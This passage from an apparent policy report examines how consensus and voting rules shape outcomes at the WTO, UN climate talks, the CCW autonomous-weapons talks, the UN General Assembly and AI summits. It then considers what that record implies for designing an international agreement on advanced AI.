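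Argentina's proposal is the strictest. A member that wanted to keep a plurilateral agreement out of the treaty would have to name a vital national interest in writing and prove its case. Australia would keep the present rule for fundamental decisions but use a test from the international standards body ISO for procedural ones. Under that test, consensus exists unless an important part of the interests concerned maintains its opposition, so a small state objecting alone might not be able to block a decision.

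The United States has proposed "interim plurilaterals", agreements that a group of members would try out for a fixed period before asking to add them to the treaty. The group would need nobody's permission for the trial, and if an outsider still objected afterwards, it could keep the agreement outside the WTO. A separate American proposal would admit an agreement automatically once its participants accounted for an agreed share of trade in the products it covered. That would require amending Article X:9, so India would have to accept the amendment.

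Even the milder proposals have drawbacks. Under a silence procedure, a text passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Members could introduce this without amending the treaty, but Naidu warns that a small delegation that missed the deadline would have consented without meaning to. The EU suggested allowing reservations, but Article XVI bans them for the WTO's founding treaty and allows them for other WTO agreements only where those agreements permit them, although two thirds of members could change that rule.

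### What the critics fear

Members discussed decision-making for a whole day on 22 July 2026, considering twelve sets of proposals. Kanth's July article *WTO* (2026), written for the Third World Network and based on unnamed participants, reports a clear division. India, Brazil, Pakistan, Türkiye and the groups representing African, Caribbean, Pacific and least developed countries said that the consensus rule had not caused the deadlock, and blamed unkept promises, unequal rules and weak provisions for poorer members. The United States replied that members had fulfilled all their past mandates, which the WTO secretariat had just compiled in a 100-page list.

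The critics' main argument is that limits on blocking would hurt weaker countries most. They regard the veto as a treaty right that they obtained in exchange for concessions in the Uruguay Round. If an objector must convince others that its reasons are good enough, a government with few lawyers and little trade will find this harder than the United States will. Increasing the political pressure on objectors has the same bias, because a poor country that depends on a larger one's aid or market has more to lose. A ban on linking subjects would also take away one of the few ways developing countries can win concessions on farming, while a large importer could still threaten tariffs outside the meeting.

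This case is strong against any rule that lets somebody overrule an objection, but weaker against a duty to explain one. Written reasons would help chairs see what they needed to change, and the drafters of the Law of the Sea convention required something similar when conciliation failed. The critics also speak for groups whose members disagree with each other, for example over the investment agreement.

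But a duty to explain would probably not end many blocks on its own. India has already given detailed reasons for blocking the investment agreement, and the United States has done the same for its block on the Appellate Body. To stop such a block, someone would need the power to reject the objector's reasons. If a majority had that power, members would be voting on whether a state may object, which is close to voting on the decision itself.

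Katsuro Nagai of Japan, the facilitator of the talks, wrote in his report of 4 August that no member questioned decision-making by consensus. According to Kanth's August article *WTO* (2026), he also listed members' questions about how a test of "material harm" or "affected interests" would work in practice. He described the talks as a discussion, not yet a negotiation.

### Fallback votes at the climate talks

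In 2011, Papua New Guinea and Mexico proposed amending Articles 7 and 18 of the climate convention so that three quarters of the parties voting could take a decision as a last resort. The UNFCCC's agenda for COP31 in Antalya listed the proposal as "held in abeyance", meaning the parties kept it on the agenda but agreed not to discuss it. The agenda also included the two long-standing items on the rules of procedure and on decision-making.

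A year earlier, the Brazilian presidency had suggested that the draft rules, except the voting rule, apply automatically until the COP decided otherwise. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 20 November 2025* (2025) records that the Arab Group was open to holding the item on rules in abeyance, while youth organisations wanted the discussion to continue and favoured majority decisions.

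In Antalya, Tuvalu asked for a working group to examine the voting options. Monaco supported the request and the Arab Group opposed it, insisting that consensus was the only way forward, according to the Bulletin's account, which Goodfellow (2026) quotes in *The COP we need*, a blog that campaigns for voting. The Environmental Integrity Group, a six-member bloc that includes Mexico and Switzerland, wanted the parties to adopt the draft rules, including the voting rule. It also proposed holding COPs every two or three years and setting an end date for agenda items held in abeyance. The EU was ready to accept a procedural proposal from the presidency if parties could reopen the discussion at any time.

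Panama went furthest. In a letter to the presidency, quoted in *The COP We Need #6* (Goodfellow, 2026), it wrote that a simple majority should decide when consensus was impossible, as in the UN General Assembly, and that it would object to any decision that did not reform the rules. But governments that wanted to keep the consensus rule could accept a failed conference more easily than Panama could. Panama now plans to take the matter to the General Assembly, which could put pressure on governments, but only the convention's own parties can change how the COP decides.

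The first draft of the cover decision included a timetable for reform. According to Goodfellow's second update in *The COP we need* (2026), the presidencies of COP31, COP32 and COP33 would have led consultations on the process, including decision-making, with a dialogue in June 2027. The draft described the process as "consensus based", so it provided for a discussion of voting at most. The timetable was dropped along with the cover decision, and the separate item on decision-making passes to COP32.

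On 3 December 2026 Stiell, the head of the UN climate secretariat, announced reforms that the secretariat could carry out itself. In *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), he promised that it would link successive conferences in a multi-year strategy, give presidencies more advice on negotiating, conduct diplomacy throughout the year, and pay more attention to whether governments carry out what they have agreed. Better advice might have helped in Antalya, where negotiating groups complained that the presidency had stopped consulting them. But the reforms leave consensus in place, as The Straits Times' *UN climate body sets out reforms after collapse of COP31 talks* (2026) notes. Stiell offered to support further changes only if the parties agreed to request them.

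### Whether the rule can change without consensus

WTO members would need consensus to change the definition of consensus or the rule on plurilateral agreements. Defenders of the present system often say the same of any move away from consensus, but for ordinary decisions this is doubtful. Australia argues that members could start using the voting power they already have. The African Group and its allies answer that three quarters of a century of practice has made consensus the operative rule. The treaty's wording favours Australia, but a government that called a vote would still need a majority willing to depart from that practice.

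The climate convention can be amended without consensus, even though adopting rules of procedure requires it. Under Article 15, the parties must first try to reach consensus on an amendment, but if they fail, three quarters of those present and voting can adopt it. If all 198 parties voted, Papua New Guinea and Mexico's proposal would need 149 votes, so it would take 50 parties to block it.

*UN Climate summits don't have to keep failing* (2026), an opinion article by Kumi Naidoo, Johan Rockström and Irene Vélez-Torres, calls the requirement for consensus a belief with no basis in the rules. This makes the change to voting sound easier than it is, because the COP also has no general rule that would let a president count votes. Supporters would first have to persuade the COP to take up an item it has agreed not to discuss.

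An amendment would also take effect only after three quarters of the parties had ratified it, and only for those that had. If 150 governments ratified a voting rule and 48 did not, the 48 could argue that decisions passed by vote do not apply to them, and the COP might have to work under two rules at once. The parties could therefore legally adopt a fallback vote without consensus, but it would work properly only if nearly every government accepted it.

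### How the Montreal Protocol made voting acceptable

Article 2 of the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets the parties tighten limits on substances the treaty already controls, through decisions called adjustments. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt an adjustment by a two-thirds majority of those voting, which must include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The adjustment then binds every party, including those that voted against it, normally after six months and without ratification.

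In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol used an adjustment to turn a planned 50 per cent cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, into a complete phase-out. They adopted it by consensus and seem never to have needed a vote on an adjustment since. The protocol is therefore more a precedent for having a fallback vote than for using one. The possibility of a vote may have helped the parties reach consensus, because a government that knows it could lose a vote has less reason to hold out.

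Several features made this power tolerable. Governments accepted it when they joined the treaty, before they knew which adjustments they would dislike. The power covers only the pace and size of cuts in listed substances, and adding a new substance requires an amendment that binds only the governments that ratify it. Since 1990, the separate majorities have stopped rich and poor countries from imposing adjustments on each other, and a fund has paid developing countries' extra costs. Companies were also finding substitutes for these substances. After an initial period, a government that still objected could leave the treaty with a year's notice.

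Climate negotiators could copy some of this by limiting voting to reporting rules or work programmes and requiring majorities among both donors and recipients of climate finance. But the United States and some EU countries refused a double majority in 1995, and fossil fuels matter far more to the economies that sell them than CFCs did to the economies that sold those.

### What outvoting a major power achieves

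The result of a vote in Antalya would have depended on the majority required. Supporters claimed that 130-odd countries backed the Dubai wording on fossil fuels. That is well above the 100 needed for a simple majority of all the parties, close to the 132 needed for two thirds, and well short of three quarters. If the rival count of more than 100 countries against the roadmap was also right, a simple majority could have passed the Dubai wording and defeated the roadmap. The conference would then have had a cover decision, though not the one that the EU's most ambitious allies wanted.

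Losing that vote would not have made Saudi Arabia produce less oil. This is the usual objection to voting, and the Law of the Sea convention provides some evidence for it. The United States voted against the convention in 1982, mainly because of its rules on deep-sea mining, and other industrial countries abstained and then declined to join. In 1994, shortly before the convention took effect, the majority had to give up much of what it had won, and governments rewrote the mining rules to meet many of those objections. Most of the industrial countries then joined, but the United States still has not.

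But the vote did produce a treaty that covers many subjects besides mining and that most of the world has joined. The objection is strongest when a decision depends on the outvoted state's own conduct, as with a binding emissions target or a tariff cut, and much weaker when the other states can carry out the decision themselves. A COP majority could set up a dialogue on voting or instruct the secretariat to follow up a roadmap even if several oil exporters objected. An outvoted power could still retaliate by withholding money or, as Russia did in 2013, by obstructing the next agenda.

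Willing governments can already do much of this outside the formal process. A fallback vote would also let them use the convention's secretariat, budget and authority. The governments behind the e-commerce agreement are still trying to secure the equivalent at the WTO.

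## How the UN and AI summits adopt texts, and who declines to join

A government's options for opposing an AI text depend on the forum. In the UN General Assembly, it can demand a vote, which it will usually lose. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, it can block the text. At an AI summit, it can leave its name off the declaration while other governments go ahead. The United States has used all three options since the start of 2025.

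### Resolutions without a vote

In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, an American draft promoting "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems and respect for human rights. More than 120 other members backed the draft, and it passed without a vote, according to Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). China co-sponsored it, according to the Morning Star's report on a second AI resolution, which the Assembly adopted that July. China drafted the second resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and it also passed without a vote, with American support. Both resolutions were non-binding and covered only civilian uses, so the two rivals gave up little by letting each other's texts pass.

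In August 2025 the Assembly created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research in a yearly report. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments, companies and campaigners discuss policy. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, welcomed the consensus on this resolution, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States did not block consensus on the AI resolution, although at the same meeting it demanded a vote on a routine text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against it.

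Six months later, the United States changed course and asked for a recorded vote on the 40 people the Secretary-General had recommended for the panel. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the organisation to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Paraguay also voted no, and Tunisia abstained; the UN's summary includes no reason for either decision. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because it objected to a Russian nominee, whom it linked to a state-owned bank. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, according to The Republic.

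Uruguay, speaking for the main group of developing countries, regretted that anyone had called a vote. But the vote had little practical effect, since the experts took up their posts the same month. It also did not show where 72 of the Assembly's 193 members stood, because they did not take part. Britain, which voted for the panel, urged the experts to agree on how to handle differences of opinion and to publish their procedures, matters the Assembly had left to them.

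The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* counts more than 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reports more than 170 countries. El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and later issued a summary in their own names, which listed "emerging areas of convergence", including the need to protect children and to narrow the gap between countries with and without AI infrastructure. The summary resembles an ASEAN chair's statement, since no government had to accept its wording and none could block it. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, describe the dialogue as a space for deliberation. The attendance was a success by that standard, but the meeting did not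 test whether the delegations could agree on anything.

In November, the Assembly's Second Committee, which handles economic questions, voted on a Russian draft affirming the UN's role in convening discussions of civilian AI. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Abstentions do not count under the Assembly's rules, so 79 votes were enough even though 104 members had voted no or abstained. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. The EU said it was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before the real discussions had begun, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand described their objections as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money to help poorer countries take part in the second dialogue. Russia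 replied that the draft did not duplicate anything, and Cuba said developing countries needed a say in the rules.

The resolution that created the panel passed without a vote. The Russian draft was less demanding but met far more opposition. Many of the objectors had supported the panel and the dialogue that the draft endorsed. They seem to have opposed the draft partly because of its sponsor and timing, so the vote count is not a reliable measure of their views on AI.

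### Twelve years of talks on autonomous weapons

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers, through five protocols. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Since 2014 they have discussed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, but have never agreed to negotiate a protocol on them. Instead, they have changed the mandates for these talks a few words at a time.

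| Year | What the parties agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 2021 | "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" |
| 2023 | "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" |
| 2026 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The first wording comes from the mandate reproduced in United Nations (2022). Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, called it shockingly inadequate after eight years of discussion. In 2023 the parties added that the experts should work "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty or a set of guidelines. The speech in the Government of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62* calls this "a carefully crafted formula". Governments that disagreed about a treaty could all accept the formula only because it postponed the question.

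A single party can also use the rule to obstruct procedure, as Russia did at the climate talks in Bonn in 2013. In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules for the CCW's annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers, including campaign groups. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) reports that the parties had to hold all three days of the meeting informally.

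Support for negotiations grew nonetheless. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that considered the experts' draft a sufficient basis for negotiating. A year later the number had passed 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), which would be more than half of the parties. In early September 2026 the expert group adopted its final report by consensus, its Dutch chair told a preparatory meeting recorded by the United Nations. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed definition of such weapons as a first step towards treaty talks.

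### The night of 20 November 2026

The parties had to decide what to do with that report at the Seventh Review Conference, which opened on a Monday with Russia blocking the agenda. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the week in detail, in a newsletter whose publisher campaigns for a treaty. A clear majority initially backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted to finish in one year. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets.

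On Friday the supporters of a treaty began to make concessions. They proposed a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed to understand, then a protocol, then an instrument "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". Delegates said in the corridors that the head of its delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

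The parties to the UN talks on autonomous weapons agreed to continue them for two more years, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026), Ziegler stresses that the parties failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate binding rules.

Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, and reports that both had weakened the text in September and again during the conference. In his account of the last few hours, he mentions specific objections only from Russia. Both countries already had the veto over binding rules that he concludes the outcome gives them, since even a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus" would have let either block the protocol at the end. The supporters instead lost an acknowledgement that the talks were meant to produce law. They gained a little,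 since the parties are now supposed to draft an instrument, whereas in 2023 they had agreed only to formulate elements of one.

The supporters accepted the final wording rather than go home without a mandate. A day later in Antalya, the EU and its allies refused the final wording of the climate pact.

### The same subject in the General Assembly

Russia and the United States cannot block General Assembly resolutions, so votes there better show how isolated the two countries are. The first three results below come from the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, which covers one meeting in December 2025.

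| Subject of the vote | For | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| Military uses of AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 |
| AI in the control of nuclear weapons, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |
| Members of the AI panel, February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 |
| Russian draft on AI governance, November 2026 (committee) | 79 | 57 | 47 |

Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons, and China abstained. *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA* reports that support for the yearly resolution rose from 152 votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024. Support has since been stable, with 163 states backing the latest resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

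The majority has used these votes cautiously. In December 2025 it asked the CCW's parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations", which sent the matter back to the body where Russia has a veto. The Assembly could instead start its own treaty talks, much as it stepped in to take over the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013. Supporters have hesitated because several of the largest military powers opposed the resolution or abstained, and would probably stay out of such a treaty.

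In the resolution on nuclear weapons, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The nine opponents included Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States, six of the nine nuclear-armed states that would have had to obey the demand. On the same day, 167 members supported the broader resolution on military AI, whose main practical result was three days of informal discussions. Governments were much more willing to support a chance to exchange views than a demand about specific weapons.

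The United States had voted for a similar resolution on military AI in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States explained its reversal by saying the resolution risked leading to a global regime with central control over a critical technology. Since the two texts were similar, the change of government in Washington is a likelier cause than this objection.

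### Declarations that governments may leave unsigned

The AI summits have no founding treaty and no voting rule. The host circulates a declaration, negotiates it with the governments it most wants to include, and publishes it with a list of the governments that agreed.

| Declaration | Who joined | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI state present stayed out |
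| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | US, UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 86 countries and two organisations, including the US, UK and China | No leading AI state |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | US, China, Google, Meta |

At Bletchley Park in England, governments recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and promised to study the risks together. In Seoul, ministers agreed to work out shared thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe unless reduced. They hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit, in Paris, but that summit produced no agreed thresholds.

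The Paris statement of February 2025 was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and environmentally sustainable. Britain declined to sign because it thought the text had too little practical detail on global governance and too little on national security. The United States did not publish a comparable explanation for not signing, but its vice-president, JD Vance, warned in his speech there that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain wanted the text to cover at least one area more fully, while the American government was wary of international rules altogether, so no single change would obviously have satisfied both. If adopting the statement had required consensus, their objections might have blocked it.

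A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, a list of voluntary initiatives on subjects such as skills, access to computing power and energy efficiency. The American delegation told the summit that it rejected global governance of AI, so it evidently did not consider the declaration a form of global governance.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which France organised in November 2026, was much smaller. Its signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promise to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

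A separate series of summits deals with military AI. More than 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a modest call to action in The Hague in 2023. About 60 backed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. In February 2026 in A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed principles on matters such as testing, training and clear chains of command, and neither the United States nor China endorsed them.

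### Whether wider agreement means weaker promises

The military AI summits fit the idea that governments join a text more readily when it requires less of them. Fewer governments signed as the documents became more specific. The New Delhi declaration, which contains almost no commitments, won the most support. The Assembly's votes on military and nuclear AI follow the same pattern.

But a small group can also write a weak text, especially if it hopes others will join later or if companies negotiate their own obligations. Only six countries back the Paris Call, and its phrase "where appropriate" leaves the signatories free to decide when outsiders may test a model. Bletchley included both the United States and China, yet its language about catastrophic harm was blunter than anything in the broader Paris statement. Governments could agree to that language more easily because it acknowledged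 a danger without promising to limit it.

In the autonomous weapons talks, the larger group of states backed the stronger text. The 164 Assembly members endorsed future negotiations, while the CCW's 128 parties could not accept the word "negotiate". The larger group went further because it did not need Russia's agreement. The need to include a particular reluctant state therefore weakens a text more than the number of states behind it does, much as Underdal's law would predict.

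The summits are also hard to compare because their subjects and hosts changed along with their membership. The fall in support for the military declarations between 2024 and 2026 coincided with a new American administration and a quarrel between the United States and its European allies. At the Spanish summit, the Dutch defence minister described another reason for caution, a prisoner's dilemma in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrain themselves while their adversaries move ahead.

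### What the others lose when a state stays out

The main advantage of a declaration that states may leave unsigned is that hold-outs are less able to block it. The other governments in Paris still had their statement after Britain and the United States declined to sign. In Geneva, Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" kept it out of the text for every party to the CCW, including those that wanted it.

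The advantage is smaller than it looks, because hosts often weaken a draft to keep a powerful government among the signatories. The United States or China can change a text a great deal by threatening not to sign, since a declaration on AI has less influence without them, but a small state that makes the same threat will rarely change much.

How much a declaration loses when countries decline to join depends on its purpose. A statement of principles or a plan to share training courses loses much less than a promise to require outside testing of AI models before release. Suppose ten companies make the most capable models, seven in the United States, two in China and one elsewhere. If every government except the United States and China made the testing promise, it would directly cover only one of the ten companies. The signatories could also test the other nine companies' models before allowing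 them into their own markets, but they could not stop those companies from training dangerous models or using them internally.

The organisers of the Paris Call partly avoided this problem by inviting companies to sign for themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft could therefore make promises that the American government had not made. Those promises last only as long as the companies want to keep them, since no signatory government has authority over most of what they do in the United States. Nobody has promised under the Call to report a serious incident at Google, Meta or a Chinese developer.

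## What the record implies for agreements on advanced AI

Governments have not yet negotiated a binding limit on advanced AI, so the trade and climate talks are only indirect evidence of how such a negotiation would go. The comparison is imperfect because a few countries and companies lead in AI, a single party outside an agreement might undo everyone else's restraint, and the technology changes faster than treaties do.

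### How AI differs from trade and climate

Even fewer countries lead in advanced AI than dominate greenhouse gas emissions. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that most frontier development is centred in the United States and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every mental task. The paper's draft treaty is unusually explicit about who would decide what.

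A country that stays out of a trade agreement mostly misses out on its benefits, and one that stays out of a climate agreement adds its own emissions to the total. An outsider to an agreement limiting AI could train the model that everyone else agreed not to train. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

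An agreement that only requires governments to exchange accident reports can work even if a country stays out. But if governments believe, as Scher and colleagues do, that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone, they cannot let even one country with enough chips to build it stay out.

In Maggi and Morelli's model, unanimity suits an action that fails unless everyone takes part. A limit on AI seems to fit that description, except that it needs only the states able to train the restricted AI systems, not all 193 UN members. Each of those states can hold out for concessions under any voting rule, because the limit is worth little without its participation.

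Compliance would also be harder to check. An exporter discovers a broken tariff promise when it pays the duty, and fuel statistics give a fair estimate of a country's emissions. Large AI chip clusters are fairly easy to find, but outsiders cannot easily tell what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, in monitored facilities. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to detect forbidden research on better algorithms. An agreement of this kind would need a standing body that makes decisions all year, whereas the Paris Agreement can run on yearly conferences.

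### How far AI moves during a negotiation

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their progress by time horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 per cent horizon as the length of task, in the time a human expert needs, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. In METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

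If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double nearly seven times during a two-year negotiation. The models available at the signing could then complete tasks about 100 times as long as the models available at the opening session could. Over a one-year negotiation, the increase would be about tenfold.

The measure covers mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and it does not measure danger. Models do worse on work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A hundredfold longer horizon also does not mean that a model is a hundred times as capable. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) finds that going from 3 minutes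 to 30 was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The growth rate looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the human completion times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent, while a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects all models equally would not change the factor of 100.

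*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam 2026) raises a more serious objection. It argues from OpenAI's and Google's own figures that horizons on real research work are far shorter than the trend implies, and that OpenAI's grew much more slowly between June and October. Even if the doubling time that matters for policy were twice METR's, horizons would still grow tenfold in two years, and negotiators would be writing rules for systems that did not exist when they started.

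### A universal framework

On 23 November 2026, at the close of an AI safety summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he wanted credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful systems and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He did not specify how governments would adopt the framework, but in the UN they would normally seek consensus first.

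The best argument for including every country is that companies can move. If only some countries limit training, a developer can build its next data centre in a country that doesn't. Governments that helped to write the rules may also be more willing to enforce them. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention is an encouraging precedent because negotiators in Geneva agreed by consensus on a ban with intrusive inspections, although they needed more than a decade.

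The main objection is that the least willing of the leading states would set the limit, and the United States has already said that it rejects global governance of AI. Having more members also adds more subjects to the agenda. In Barbados, participants asked for shared regional pools of AI chips as well as stronger safety institutions, and Prime Minister Mia Mottley said every country should be able to build AI on its own terms. Money and chips could help win poorer countries' consent, but each new subject gives another government something to hold out for. The Antalya Pact grew unwieldy in much the same way. The campaign will also need a new leader, since Guterres leaves office at the end of December, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes.

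### Leading states first

A group of leading states could instead agree among themselves and let others join later. States that have no advanced AI to restrain could not then veto the agreement. It could take effect once members held an agreed share of the world's AI chips, just as the WTO's Information Technology Agreement took effect once its participants accounted for 90 per cent of world trade in the products it covered. Outsiders would miss some of the benefits. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, for example, only members could own or run the chips and factories that might otherwise lead to superintelligence.

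A 90 per cent threshold worked for computers because the 10 per cent of trade left outside the agreement did little harm. With AI, the 10 per cent of chips left outside might be enough to train the model members feared. Scher and colleagues would respond with export controls, sanctions and, if necessary, other measures to disrupt the outsider's project. States that had no part in writing the rules would probably resent this pressure, as the objectors in Copenhagen resented being left out of the drafting. In this case, they would also be asked to give up a technology.

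The smallest useful group would be the United States and China. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for serious incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). At that summit, Xi Jinping urged safeguards and Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to the headline of *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, the two countries agreed to establish "minimum guardrails", according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026).

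A deal between two governments needs only their consent, which any serious limit on advanced AI would need anyway. It can also be a basis for a wider agreement. The Paris Agreement took some of its wording from the 2014 climate announcement by the United States and China. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 parties.

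That treaty also illustrates the main objection, because it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons and called for all other countries to go without them. Two AI powers could likewise write rules that preserved their lead. Negotiations between only two parties can still be slow. Scher and colleagues note that the START treaty on nuclear arms took nine years of intermittent negotiation. The autumn agreements are still limited. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the new channel, and BigGo Finance reports that the United States tightened limits on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting.

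### Self-set commitments with common review

Governments could also copy the Paris Agreement, with each country setting its own limits on AI and all of them reviewing the results. Any country could then tighten its limits without asking the others. This approach would suit the current American government. In September 2026, Trump brought together technology executives who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). A common review could add outside scrutiny to promises companies have already made.

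In a Paris-style agreement on AI, one weak pledge could matter more than all the strong ones. A low climate target makes the world slightly warmer, but a country with a loose AI limit could host the most dangerous model. The Paris timetable would also be far too slow. Its parties take stock every five years, which is almost 17 doublings at METR's current rate, and some submitted their latest plans 21 months late, which is nearly six doublings. The main purpose of an AI review would be to judge whether limits were adequate, which the Paris review cannot do.

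Governments could adopt these designs in sequence. Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and confidence-building measures, and add restrictions as governments became more worried. The climate record supports starting with an understanding among the leading states, as happened before the Paris Agreement, but the fate of the Copenhagen Accord suggests that such an understanding may not be enough.

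### One decision rule or several

An AI agreement would need at least four kinds of decision: adopting the text, updating technical limits, ordering inspections and responding to emergencies. Most people who argue over consensus treat an agreement as a single decision. Scher and colleagues propose a separate procedure for each kind of decision. Their proposal includes an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body under a Director-General.

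| Decision | Who decides in the draft |
|---|---|
| Overall policy, the budget, the choice of Director-General | The Council, by consensus |
| Special "challenge" inspections | The Council must approve |
| Ordinary changes to technical rules | The technical body proposes; any Council member can veto |
| Urgent changes to limits on training | The Director-General, at once, for 30 days |
| A training run of medium size, in any member country | American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |

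With only two Council members, a majority vote would be the same as consensus. Voting becomes an alternative only if the Council grows to three or more members, and the two founders would then have to accept that they might be outvoted.

No government has tried any of these rules on AI, so judgments about which would work are inferences from other treaties. Buchanan and Tullock's trade-off implies that consensus makes less sense as delay becomes more harmful.

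### Adopting the founding text

Requiring consensus seems acceptable for the founding text, because a state that dislikes the text can refuse to ratify it under any adoption rule. If one state blocks the text, supporters can also take it to another forum. In 1996 India blocked the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in Geneva, where negotiators needed consensus, and supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

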